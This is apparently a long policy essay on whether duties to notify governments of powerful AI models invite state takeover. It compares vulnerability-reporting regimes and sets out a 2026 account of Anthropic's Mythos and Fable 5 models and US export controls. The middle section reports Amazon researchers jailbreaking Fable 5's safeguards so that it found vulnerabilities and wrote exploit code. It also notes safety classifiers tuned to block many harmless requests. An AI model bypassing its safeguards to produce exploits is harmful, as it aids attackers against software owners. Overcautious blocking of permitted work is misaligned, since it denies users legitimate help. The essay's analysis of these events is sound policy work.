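In July 2021 three Chinese agencies issued rules that require companies to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The rules also cover the Chinese subsidiaries of American groups, according to Linklaters' *US China tech between an IT rock and a hard place*. Companies report mostly to stay out of trouble. In late 2021 Alibaba's cloud business told the developers of Log4j, a widely used free software tool, about a severe flaw in it but did not promptly tell the ministry. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba for six months.

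Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, a study for the Atlantic Council, found that the industry ministry shares the reports with the country's computer emergency response center, whose partners include a regional office of the Ministry of State Security. The security ministry conducts most of China's cyberespionage abroad, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022). This is good evidence that spies can read the reports, but it does not show that they used a particular one in an attack.

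Microsoft's data partly fill the gap. In 2022 the company reported that Chinese state hackers had been using more previously unknown flaws since the rule took effect, and judged that the rule was a likely reason. But one year of data is limited evidence, and Chinese hackers have other sources of flaws. According to Lawfare, contractors believed that the security agencies also passed them flaws found at a Chinese hacking contest. The case against the rule is therefore strong but circumstantial.

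Without the rule, China's agencies would have found some of these flaws, but later and after spending more money and time. According to The Record, intelligence services and military hackers spend millions of dollars and thousands of hours looking for them. The first premise holds here as well as the third, since the state learns something from the notice that it would probably not have known in time. The state did not have to seize a company, and the firms may never find out what happened to their reports.

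The American government also keeps some flaws for spying and attack. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose current charter the White House published in 2017, civilian and security agencies decide together whether to keep a flaw that the government has found or bought, or to tell the manufacturer. The charter favors disclosure in most cases but allows exceptions, including for flaws obtained under a confidentiality agreement. The government said that it disclosed 39 flaws in 2023 but did not say how many it kept. The NSA had kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years when somebody stole and published it. In May 2017 the WannaCry attackers used it to disrupt British hospitals and many other organizations. Unlike the Chinese rule, the American process does not oblige companies to report anything, and at least some of the officials involved have the job of arguing that flaws should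 be fixed.

European experts feared that their own governments would behave more like China's. The EU's proposed Cyber Resilience Act required manufacturers to report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers were exploiting it. A letter in EDRi's *Make vulnerability disclosure in the Cyber Resilience Act more secure, not less* (2023) argued that manufacturers can rarely fix a flaw in a day, so dozens of government agencies could end up with live databases of unpatched software. That October, 56 experts signed a second letter, the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023). Computer Weekly quoted their objections that the proposal did not restrict offensive use of the reports and that a skilled person could reconstruct a flaw just from knowing it existed. The EFF, a digital rights group that joined the letter,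 warned that governments might add the flaws to their "offensive arsenals".

The EU kept the 24-hour deadline, and the duty began to apply on September 11, 2026. Manufacturers report to national cybersecurity teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the teams can sometimes delay passing a report on. Less than three months of reporting is too little to judge the experts' fears. But unlike China, the EU requires reports only of flaws that attackers are already using, which makes those fears less likely to come true. An agency gains less by keeping such a flaw secret, because others already know about it and the victims may soon discover it.

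### Weapons, recipients and the expectation of war

Three factors could plausibly explain why the responses differed: whether the state could immediately use the technology as a weapon, whether a military or intelligence body heard about it, and whether officials expected a war.

| Case | Usable as a weapon at once? | Military or intelligence recipient? | War expected? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
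| Fission, United States | No, it needed a huge industrial effort | Yes, alongside the president | Yes, Europe was already at war | Two slow years, then a state project and monopoly |
| Radio | No, though a navy could use it at once | Yes, the Navy | No, one had just ended | A private national company within seven months |
| Cryptography | No, it mainly protects messages | Yes, the NSA | Not soon, despite the Cold War | Secrecy orders, then voluntary review |
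| Software flaws, China | Yes | Yes, through a civilian ministry | Not soon, but spying never stops | Spies gain access, and firms keep their products |
| Software flaws, EU | Yes | Not by design | Varies by country | Too early to tell |

The type of agency that received the information does not by itself explain much about what governments did. Military or intelligence bodies received it in all four cases with a known outcome, and they responded differently each time. A case in which only a civilian regulator knew would be a useful comparison, but the European one is too new. China's experience suggests that the official recipient matters less than who reads the report afterward.

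A state seems able to act faster and more quietly when it can use what it is told immediately. The Manhattan Project took years and, by Ord's figures, employed about one American in a thousand at its peak, most of whom could not be told its purpose. A few officials can copy a flaw report in an afternoon. War also affects the scale of the response. It is hard to imagine Roosevelt spending $1.8 billion on an unproven weapon in peacetime, and even in wartime he waited for better evidence. A fourth feature, whether the state already has the capability, may be just as important. The NSA already had it, so it concentrated on keeping others from catching up.

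Officials might be able to use a frontier model at once, as with a flaw, but a notice about the model would not contain it. They would still have to get it from the company, as the Navy had to get the alternator from General Electric. This makes AI reports less dangerous than flaw reports, unless a law also requires the company to hand over the model weights. Ord also points out that, unlike with the bomb, private companies may lead the development of new technologies that are not themselves weapons.

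These cases can't show how often notice leads to acquisition. Historians write mostly about warnings that led to action, and for every famous letter to a president there may be many like Szilard's patent, which sat in a British file. Three of the four main cases are American, and their features overlap too much to separate the effects. The cases can still refute sweeping claims. Governments don't always acquire what they are told about, as the cryptographers found, and giving notice through a civilian ministry does not keep a report away from spies.

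Different cases could also have given a more reassuring picture, or a worse one. In 1974 leading American biologists publicly warned that new techniques for combining DNA from different species might create dangerous organisms, and asked colleagues to suspend some experiments. Two years later the U.S. government issued safety guidelines for the research it funded. The Soviet government, which had access to the same warning, used genetic engineering in a secret biological weapons program.

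## What happened in the United States in 2026 when the government learned of powerful models

In 2026 the American government used an AI model to look for weaknesses in foreign networks, and in June it issued an order that led the developer to switch off the next model in the same family for everyone. Officials heard about some models from the companies that built them, but they learned of the problem behind the June order from another company's researchers. These events offer some evidence on whether notice from a developer leads the state to acquire a capability.

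### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and said that the model was too good at attacking software for a general release. It gave access to around 40 organizations, 12 of which it named, mainly so that they could find flaws in their own systems before somebody else did. A company official said that Anthropic had also briefed the Commerce Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian networks, on what Mythos could do. No federal law required this briefing, though it resembled the notice Anthropic had promised in an earlier version of its safety policy.

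CISA had been briefed on Mythos, but Axios reported on April 21 that it was not among the organizations with access. The Commerce Department's testing center reportedly was trying the model out. Two days earlier, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had cited two sources who said the NSA was using it. One of them said its use was spreading within the Defense Department, which oversees the NSA and had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk only weeks before. So an agency that breaks into foreign networks could use the model, while the agency that defends civilian networks had only been told about it. China's rule on software flaws has a similar result, but there the state passes the reports along, whereas in the United States Anthropic decided who could use the model.

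The White House negotiated for wider access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) described discussions in mid-April about using Mythos across the federal government. On April 17 Anthropic's Dario Amodei met the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and both sides called the meeting productive. None of the reports mentions an order or a threat to obtain the model. Some officials disliked Anthropic but conceded that what it was building could be useful to the country, or harmful in the wrong hands.

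At first nobody outside the government knew what the NSA was doing with Mythos. Some of the work was defensive. eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic's Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* relayed a Bloomberg report that the agency had tested the model on Microsoft's software. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic's Mythos Finds Critical Flaws in Classified US Systems* described an exercise in which Mythos found weaknesses in the government's own secret networks. Supporters of notification want this kind of testing because officials who know what a model can break have a chance to fix it first.

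But the NSA also used Mythos for offense. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed a handful of engineers inside the agency to help it use the model and adapt it for specialized tasks. According to Tom's Hardware's summary, the newspaper's sources expected Mythos to be useful for breaking into the networks of countries such as China and Iran. In August a New York Times investigation, which also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), gave more detail. Officials said the NSA had permission to use versions of Mythos on an "experimental" basis, both to test American military defenses and to look for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Current and former officials also described tests of whether it could hack into highly protected foreign systems. A senior official who had recently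 left the government said giving up the model would have been "unilateral disarmament".

These accounts rest on unnamed sources, and looking for a way into a network is a step short of breaking in. The Financial Times's sources didn't know whether Anthropic's engineers were helping with live operations. In September, China's top intelligence official, Chen Yixin, named Mythos as a danger to his country's critical infrastructure. He did not allege that anyone had used it against China (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*), though he might not have said so if he knew. Still, two newspapers with their own sources described much the same thing, and it would be odd for an agency whose job is to get into foreign networks to test the best available tool only on its own networks.

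This is the best evidence so far for the third premise, that a state will want a dangerous capability for itself. The Defense Department had publicly called Anthropic a security risk, and within weeks one of its own agencies, the NSA, was using the company's most dangerous model. The NSA used the model, Mythos, for offense, although Anthropic was offering it to selected institutions to help them build defenses, as Semafor pointed out.

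These events give much less support to the first premise. Anthropic announced Mythos publicly in the same month, so NSA staff could have learned of it without the confidential briefing. The briefing may have given officials a few days' warning and some technical detail, but the NSA needed the model itself to search a Chinese network for flaws, and Anthropic supplied it.

### The executive order of June 2

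Mythos also changed the administration's policy. For its first year, the administration had left AI companies mostly alone, on the advice of David Sacks. Then officials drafted an executive order that would have required developers to submit their models for a 90-day government safety review. Trump scrapped the draft in May. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Sacks and others had persuaded him that 90 days was too long and would help Chinese competitors.

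Trump's June 2 order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", kept early access but made it voluntary. A developer can let the government use a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other partners. Officials assess models against classified benchmarks, and the NSA helps decide which models the scheme covers. The order also rules out a licensing requirement, so it gives no official the power to require approval before release.

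The lack of compulsion makes this look better for the companies than the draft, but the timing of access matters more for the takeover argument. The 30 days come before the release to *other partners*, which can be well before the public release. If Anthropic had followed this schedule with Mythos Preview, the government could have had the model before any of the 40 organizations that were supposed to repair their systems with it. For up to a month, the NSA and the developer might be almost the only ones able to use the capability. An agency that wanted to attack foreign networks would have its best chance in those weeks, before the software's owners had found and fixed the same flaws.

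Involving the NSA is reasonable because it knows more about computer attacks than any other part of the government. There is also a case for keeping the benchmarks secret, since developers could train their models to do well on public ones and attackers could learn from them. But secrecy means outsiders can't easily tell whether officials chose to cover a model because it is dangerous or because it would be useful.

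Anthropic helped design this permanent channel to the government. It said it had worked with officials for ten weeks as they developed the approach, which puts the start in about the third week of April, soon after the Mythos announcement. The talks involved the White House's cyber and science offices, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and national security agencies, several more than the two agencies Anthropic had briefed at first.

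In early August the administration called in executives from the largest developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to explain how reviews of new models would work. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that officials told them the government *would* review new models, to make sure nobody could use them to make biological weapons, break into classified American systems or get into the networks that control nuclear weapons. These fears are reasonable, and they point toward restraint. But a review described this way sounds much less voluntary than the June order, and the White House had already shown in June what it could do to a developer that released a model it was worried about.

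The review exempts open models, which anyone can download and alter. Many of these models come from Chinese firms. An executive at one of the companies, who would not be quoted by name for fear of angering the administration, said the exemption made no sense, since open models can be just as dangerous. A proponent of the takeover argument might suspect that the government exempted open models because it needs no special access to a model it can download. A more mundane explanation is that Washington has no practical way to make a Chinese company wait for its approval.

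### The suspension of Fable 5

On June 9, a week after the order, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Claude Fable 5, the same model with heavy safeguards, went on general sale. Separate AI systems called classifiers checked each conversation and blocked requests that looked like hacking. Anthropic set them cautiously, so they also blocked many harmless requests. The government already knew about both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), American officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch.

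The new information came from researchers at Amazon, who had found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable 5 to get around its safeguards. The model identified a number of software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. The report reached the government within three days of the launch, though Anthropic did not say who had passed it on. Officials seem to have first asked for Fable to be withdrawn voluntarily. Politico reported that Amodei resisted these requests, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

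At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

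#### How an export-control letter works

Export law mostly works through published lists of goods, software and technology that need a license for particular countries. But the Commerce Department's rules also let it require a license for a particular product by sending a single company what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, if there is a risk that somebody will put the product to a dangerous use. The department does not need to give public notice or invite comments first. It used such a letter in April 2025 to stop Nvidia from selling one of its AI chips to China, and the June 12 directive appears to have been another.

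The directive could apply to people inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule, under which showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California counts as exporting it to that person's country. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the directive the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. It warned that companies might also have to control indirect access, such as when foreign staff use a sales tool that automatically sends requests to Fable.

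It is unclear whether the law reaches this far. Letting a foreign engineer at Anthropic read the model's code is a fairly ordinary case of deemed export. But a customer in London who types a question into Fable receives only an answer, and the Commerce Department had long advised that selling remote use of a computer is not in itself an export of the software on it. Anthropic could have argued this in court, but at a disadvantage, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts these decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge an agency. That leaves mainly constitutional claims and the claim that officials exceeded their powers. Willful violations carry up to 20 years in prison, and Anthropic complied the same evening.

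The June 2 order had ruled out licensing, but ten days later Commerce used a different law to impose something very close to it on one company. An export letter can't make a developer hand over a model, so it is a weaker tool for appropriation than the Defense Production Act. It may be a stronger way to pressure a developer, though, because it takes effect immediately and stops the company's newest product from earning money.

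#### The reasons and the objections

The administration said it acted for national security, because hostile users might jailbreak the models and use their underlying abilities. It had some grounds for worry, since Anthropic itself had said Mythos was too dangerous to release widely, and Fable had the same abilities behind its safeguards. Officials who learned of a flaw in those safeguards had to decide quickly, without knowing how serious it was. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), thought the company had brought this on itself by describing its product as a munition in every press release.

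Anthropic called the directive a misunderstanding. It said that the letter gave no details, that officials had offered only verbal evidence, and that the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. The company argued that if a narrow bypass were enough reason to recall a model, no developer could release one, because every safeguard in the industry has similar weaknesses. Anthropic believes that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process with clear rules and technical evidence.

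Anthropic's later tests make the government's case look weaker. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could write the same exploit, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in these findings, but if they are right, the directive kept foreigners from using a capability they could already get from a Chinese company.

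Export law was also an odd choice for a safety measure, because the order restricted access by nationality and a jailbreak is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to tell American users from foreign ones, American criminals would have kept their access. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic in particular or extreme hawkishness about national security. Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon makes the first possibility hard to dismiss.

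Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits on it (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). This counts against the idea that the government was trying to take the model for itself, since it would then have been unlikely to start by cutting off its own hackers. However, the government may not have considered the NSA when it imposed the limits.

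#### The return of the models, and what Anthropic promised

Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials, while Amodei stayed in the background. On June 26 Lutnick wrote to the company that its work with the government had "yielded significant progress" and that it could release Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that the letter did not mention Fable 5. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos 5, while foreign partners and the general public had to wait. For a few days, Mythos 5 was back in use even though it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, which was still unavailable.

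Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick wrote that the two sides had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

On the day the controls ended, Anthropic published a set of commitments to the government:

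- For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, chosen agencies will get expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff working beside them during the tests.
- The company will quickly notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share the safeguards it builds in response, and let them see its reports on threats before publication.
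- It will set up teams to work on shared government priorities and provide "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research.
- It will work with the government and competitors on a voluntary security standard for the industry.

The third of these goes well beyond notice. Computing capacity and staff time are among the most valuable things an AI company has, and it would have been appropriation if the state had taken them by order, but Anthropic offered them. It described the whole list as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, and it had been testing models with the government for nearly two years. But it made the offer after officials had kept its best product off the market for 18 days, and while it was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation near $1 trillion. Wingrove and Metz could not establish what the company had to do to satisfy the government,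 so nobody outside the talks can say how much of the offer was a condition for getting Fable back. The arrangement was not a takeover, but a critic who expected one could see it as a step in that direction.

### OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and the events of the fall

On June 26, the day Lutnick partly cleared Mythos 5, OpenAI announced that it would release GPT-5.6 only as a preview for government-approved partners. The company said it was acting at the administration's request and would make the model more widely available in the coming weeks. Officials must have known about GPT-5.6 before its release to make that request, and they probably learned of it from OpenAI, which had been giving the Commerce Department's testers early access to its models since 2024.

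Nobody had reported a jailbreak of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI had no public quarrel with the Pentagon. OpenAI had also just seen a competitor lose its newest models overnight, so officials hardly needed to send it a letter to get it to comply. The request left OpenAI in charge of the model but gave officials a say over who could use it. This was a form of restraint, since fewer people had the model for a while, but it was also a form of control that the June 2 order had not created. Courts were unlikely to examine it because OpenAI had no order to challenge.

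The arrangements kept changing after that. A White House accord on AI followed on September 29. According to the Washington Examiner, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton's appointment suggests that the administration sees advanced AI at least partly as an intelligence matter. But a presidential task force has no power to take a model beyond the powers its member agencies already have. The accord and the task force are also too recent to show what officials will do with the information they receive.

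### What followed from whose report

| Event in 2026 | How officials learned | What they did | What the state gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Anthropic's briefing and its public announcement | Negotiated for access | Use of the model, for defense and offense |
| Fable 5 jailbreak, June | Amazon researchers' report | Asked Anthropic to withdraw the model, then sent the export letter | At first less access, later promises of earlier access, staff and computing |
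| GPT-5.6, June | Probably from OpenAI, before release | Asked for a limited preview | A say over who could use the model |

Offensive use of Mythos Preview followed Anthropic's own disclosure, while the harshest restriction fell on Fable 5 after someone else reported a jailbreak. This contrast is weak evidence for the takeover argument because the two models were in different situations. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos Preview from the public, which left officials little to restrict, whereas Fable 5 was on sale worldwide when they heard about the jailbreak. GPT-5.6 also doesn't fit the pattern, because officials apparently learned of it from its developer and responded by slowing its release.

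In 2026 the government wanted both restraint and acquisition, which are alternatives in the takeover argument. It tried to keep the strongest hacking models away from foreigners and the public while its own agencies used them, much as the NSA had done with cryptography in the 1970s. The third premise should therefore be that the state preferred to restrain everyone else, not that it preferred owning the capability to restraining it.

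The government didn't seize any models, but that may be because it didn't need to. Anthropic gave the NSA access and apparently lent it engineers. The Pentagon did push Anthropic out, but it had nearly finished replacing Claude by August, and an official said it had put a Google model to use within four days of the model's commercial release. With willing suppliers and close substitutes, the government never had to test its legal powers to take a model, so the events of 2026 are little evidence for or against the second premise.

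California's reporting law had been in force since January, but none of these accounts mentions a report under it. Officials learned about the models from briefings and tests that the companies had agreed to, a public announcement, and a competitor's researchers. If California had repealed its law in the spring, the NSA would presumably still have had Mythos, and Commerce would presumably still have sent its letter. Voluntary access mattered much more, because it gave a working model to people who wanted to use it.

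A different administration might have acted differently with the same information. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, called this administration's approach to export controls "incoherent", and The Philadelphia Inquirer described decisions that depended more on whim and influence than on principle. The Air Force told contractors in July to remove Anthropic's products by September 1, and within a month told them to wait. Officials reversed themselves so often that their behavior is weak evidence of a settled preference for either acquisition or restraint.

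A spy agency could also use all three models the same day, as it could a software flaw. A model that was mainly good at designing new materials or running a company might interest different officials, who would move more slowly. No one in government had to decide what to do about a system that only one company would be able to build for years.

The public record is biased toward government actions that outsiders can see. Export letters and delayed releases become news within hours because customers notice when a model disappears. Most of what is known about the NSA's work with Mythos comes from anonymous sources. If another agency had secretly obtained a model and its staff had told no one, the public record of 2026 would look the same.

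## Whether early notice makes a takeover more likely than late discovery

A notification duty causes a takeover only if the takeover would not have happened without it. In 2026 American officials had several other ways of hearing about powerful models, so without early notice they would probably often find out later rather than never. A government that finds out late may do less, because the model is no longer unusual, or more, because it is alarmed and in a hurry. The takeover argument holds only if early notice is more likely to lead to a takeover than late discovery is.

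### The comparison in symbols

Suppose a company has built a model that nobody outside it knows about. A takeover means that officials gain control or use of the model that the company would not have freely given them, so an ordinary sale does not count. Let *n* be the chance of a takeover if the company notifies the state. Let *d* be the chance that the state finds out later if the company stays silent, and *l* the chance of a takeover after that discovery.

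If a state does nothing about a model it never learns of, a takeover without notice requires the state to discover the model and then decide to take it over. The chance of that is *d* × *l*, so notice raises the risk only when *n* is greater than *d* × *l*. The figures below are illustrations, not estimates.

| Illustration | *n* | *d* | *l* | Risk with notice | Risk without notice | Effect of notice |
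|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The secret will almost certainly get out | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.18 | Lowers the risk |
| The company can probably keep the secret | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.08 | Raises the risk |

The two rows differ only in the chance of discovery, and that difference reverses the result. With these values of *n* and *l*, notice makes no difference when *d* is 0.5.

Since *d* can't be more than 1, notice can lower the risk only if *l* is greater than *n*. Anyone who defends notification as a protection against takeover must believe that governments are more likely to take over after a late discovery than after a notice. If companies can keep half their secrets, a takeover has to be more than twice as likely after a late discovery. A critic of notification doesn't have to show that governments usually seize what they hear about, because even a small *n* raises the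 risk if the secret would otherwise have lasted.

A state could take over an AI company without ever learning of a particular model, so the assumption that an ignorant state does nothing is too strong. The Sanders bill, for example, would take half of every large AI company because of the company's revenue, regardless of which models it had in its data centers. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) expected governments to become more involved anyway as AI becomes militarily and economically important, and had seen no credible account of how today's light regulation could last. Suppose that in the second illustration the chance of a takeover if the state never learns of the model is 5% instead of zero. The risk without notice then rises by 0.6 × 0.05, or 0.03, to 0.11, and notice would lower the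 risk slightly instead of raising it. Nobody can estimate any of these probabilities to within a few percentage points, so this arithmetic can't settle close cases.

The formula also leaves out timing. A government that takes a model a year earlier can use it for an extra year, but courts and legislators also have that extra year to object while the company still has something to protect.

Each number requires different evidence. To estimate *n*, a researcher would need a list of notices, including the dull ones as well as the famous ones, and a count of how many ended in state control. Estimating *d* would require a record of how long companies have kept important capabilities from officials. An agency could test itself by writing down which capabilities it thinks each developer has and comparing this with what the developers later disclose. The hardest number to estimate is *l*, because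 it requires late discoveries that resemble the news officials received early, and governments rarely learn the same kind of thing both early and late.

### Why a notified government might want the model

Fear of a rival state is the usual reason to expect a high *n*. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) considered a proposal for countries to stop developing AI once tests detected hazardous abilities such as hacking or autonomous operation. They thought it would fail because militaries "desire precisely these hazardous capabilities" and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. A model that crosses a company's safety threshold, and so needs stronger protections, may therefore also become worth having to a defense official.

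The hope of a decisive military lead has a similar effect, and developers have encouraged it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as wanting a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". An official who had read that would easily see that a notice from Anthropic might have military value.

Agencies also have interests of their own. In *Locked Down*, Leicht argued that once the NSA sees new models before anyone else, its officials will realize that they could act on what they see. They could delay a release without forbidding it, by making the tests last longer or returning a call on Monday instead of Friday. This account of how early access becomes influence is plausible, but it depends on officials having the model and some say over its release, and a written summary to California's emergency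 office gives officials neither.

Some people want early information partly to keep a takeover possible. *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (Beall, 2025) called for more transparency between government and industry, and for nationalization if necessary. Beall thought the United States might have only three years to act. For someone with this view, a high *n* would not be an objection to notification, because notification would be serving one of its purposes.

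There are also reasons to expect a lower *n*. A government has little reason to take what it can buy, and an early notice may not impress officials, because it tells them that a model has passed 10^26 training operations before they have seen it do anything. The American uranium committee spent very little for two years despite a letter from Einstein.

### The case for racing, and the case that racing defeats itself

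Fear of a rival makes a takeover likely only if officials think taking control would help them win. The case for racing rests on the possibility that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, perhaps by making a rival's nuclear weapons useless. A state that held back could end up at the mercy of a rival that built it first, and a treaty would not protect it if nobody could check whether the other side was complying. Supporters add that a democracy would use such power better than a dictatorship, and that a comfortable lead would leave time to make the system safe. On this reasoning, a president who learns that an American company is close to superintelligence ought at least to speed up the company's work and protect it from spies. Sarah Kreps argued in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 essay collection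 from Perry World House and RAND, that faster development could even make relations between states more stable.

Katzke and Futerman illustrated how a government concerned mainly with its own survival could reach this conclusion while knowing the danger. Suppose American officials think building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it. They also think China has a 20% chance of building it if they hold back, an outcome they consider as bad as losing control. Building it then seems less risky to them, even though losing control might mean human extinction.

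Katzke and Futerman argue that racing to build superintelligence is a mistake on its supporters' own assumptions. If superintelligence could cancel a country's nuclear deterrent, that country would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. They see only three ways the United States could race without a serious risk of war. China might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then there would be no rival to race against. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely when it needs so much electricity and so many chips and researchers. Or China might think it could still win, in which case the race would be close and the Americans would have no spare time for safety.

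A lead is decisive only if capabilities jump faster than other countries can copy or counter them. The same jump would leave researchers the least time to learn how to control the system, and losing control of it would be as dangerous as the weapon was supposed to be. Katzke and Futerman also expected a successful project to threaten democracy at home, because the few people in charge would have the same overwhelming advantage over everyone else in the country.

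They described the choice as a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table gives these two lopsided results in an unusual order, but their argument only works with the order given here.) In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, racing gives a state a better result whatever its rival does. In the trust dilemma, a state should race only if it expects its rival to race, so the practical task is to use inspections to show each state that the other is holding back.

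With these payoffs, a state does better on average by holding back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. That threshold is low, but it depends heavily on the payoff of 0 for being left behind. If that payoff were minus 20, because being left behind means permanent subjection, the state would need to be about 72% confident that its rival would hold back. Much of the disagreement about racing is over how officials would value being left behind.

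Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reached a similar conclusion without relying on trust. They expected states to sabotage any rival project that came close to a monopoly on superintelligence. A state could begin by spying, then secretly damage a training run, hack a data center's cooling or power, and finally bomb it. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Burying the data centers would add years to construction and might still leave them open to hackers and disloyal staff. A government-run AGI project in the American desert, which satellites could easily see, would therefore invite the attacks it was supposed to make impossible.

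The standoff may not be stable. Barnett and Scher pointed out that it works only while states can see and reach each other's projects, which could change if training needed fewer chips. If superintelligence gave a smaller or more gradual advantage than both sides fear, states would have less reason to race, but their rivals would also have less reason to attack.

More recent work has developed the case against racing. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) stressed that the state that starts a race may lose it. They also noted that AI capabilities can't be counted like missiles, so two governments could each overestimate their own strength and go to war expecting to win. They thought China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so an American takeover in the name of the race would be harmful because it would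 create the rival the United States feared. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) used a mathematical model to argue that countries' self-interest could lead them to a moratorium.

These arguments affect *n* only as far as they influence the people who receive the notices. They describe what a well-informed government ought to do, and governments don't always do that. The commission that advised Congress to fund an AGI program published its advice where China could read it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang themselves feared that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control rather than fall behind. By comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton would not accept more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would set the atmosphere on fire.

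The self-defeat argument also applies mainly to the most ambitious kind of takeover. It gives a president a reason not to gather the country's developers into one secret project, but it would hardly deter an intelligence agency from accepting a month of exclusive use of a model that finds software flaws. The agency isn't seeking a monopoly on superintelligence, and a rival may never learn what it did. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang opposed such a monopoly but urged the armed forces to adopt AI, and saw no point in trying to keep governments out. Even if their argument persuaded everyone in Washington, soft nationalization could continue much as before.

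### What surprise does to a government

The Cairo Review understandably counted a loss of visibility among the triggers for deeper state control. An official who learns too late about a major training run doesn't know what else the company has kept quiet. More reports from the company won't reassure that official much, but putting government staff inside it might. The public would also be less likely to defend a company that appeared to have hidden something dangerous, especially if it had broken a reporting law to do so.

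Officials acting in haste are more likely to use crude measures. Leicht described the suspension of Fable 5 as an overreaction by an administration that did not feel included. The case only partly supports the claim that late discovery makes a takeover more likely, because officials had tested the model beforehand and then restricted it instead of seizing it. The suspension is decent evidence that surprised officials use whatever law is most readily available, but weaker evidence that they use it to acquire the technology.

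Leicht also claims, more worryingly for the long term, that officials respond to each scare with a measure that goes too far, critics force them to soften it, and some of it stays in place. Late legislation can have the same effect. His example is the PATRIOT Act, which Congress rushed through after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and which gave the executive more power. A similar law passed after a surprise involving AI could make future takeovers easier even if the government took nothing at the time.

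However, there are good reasons to think *l* could be low. If officials find out only after a model has been on sale for months, competitors may have caught up, leaving little to take that others don't have. A government that has made no plans may also be unable to take over, because it would need people who could run the model, a secure place to put it and a legal theory that might survive in court. Ordering the company to switch the model off would be much easier. Late discovery is most dangerous when the company still has a large lead and the government has already thought about how to take control.

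Early notice does not always prevent surprise. An official may file a company's notice away, as the head of the uranium committee did with Britain's findings on the atomic bomb. The government can then be as alarmed a year later as if it had never been notified, although the company will at least be able to prove that it reported the model.

### How officials would find out anyway

*d* is close to 1 for any model that a company sells, so the uncertain cases are models that a company keeps for itself or uses internally for a long time before release.

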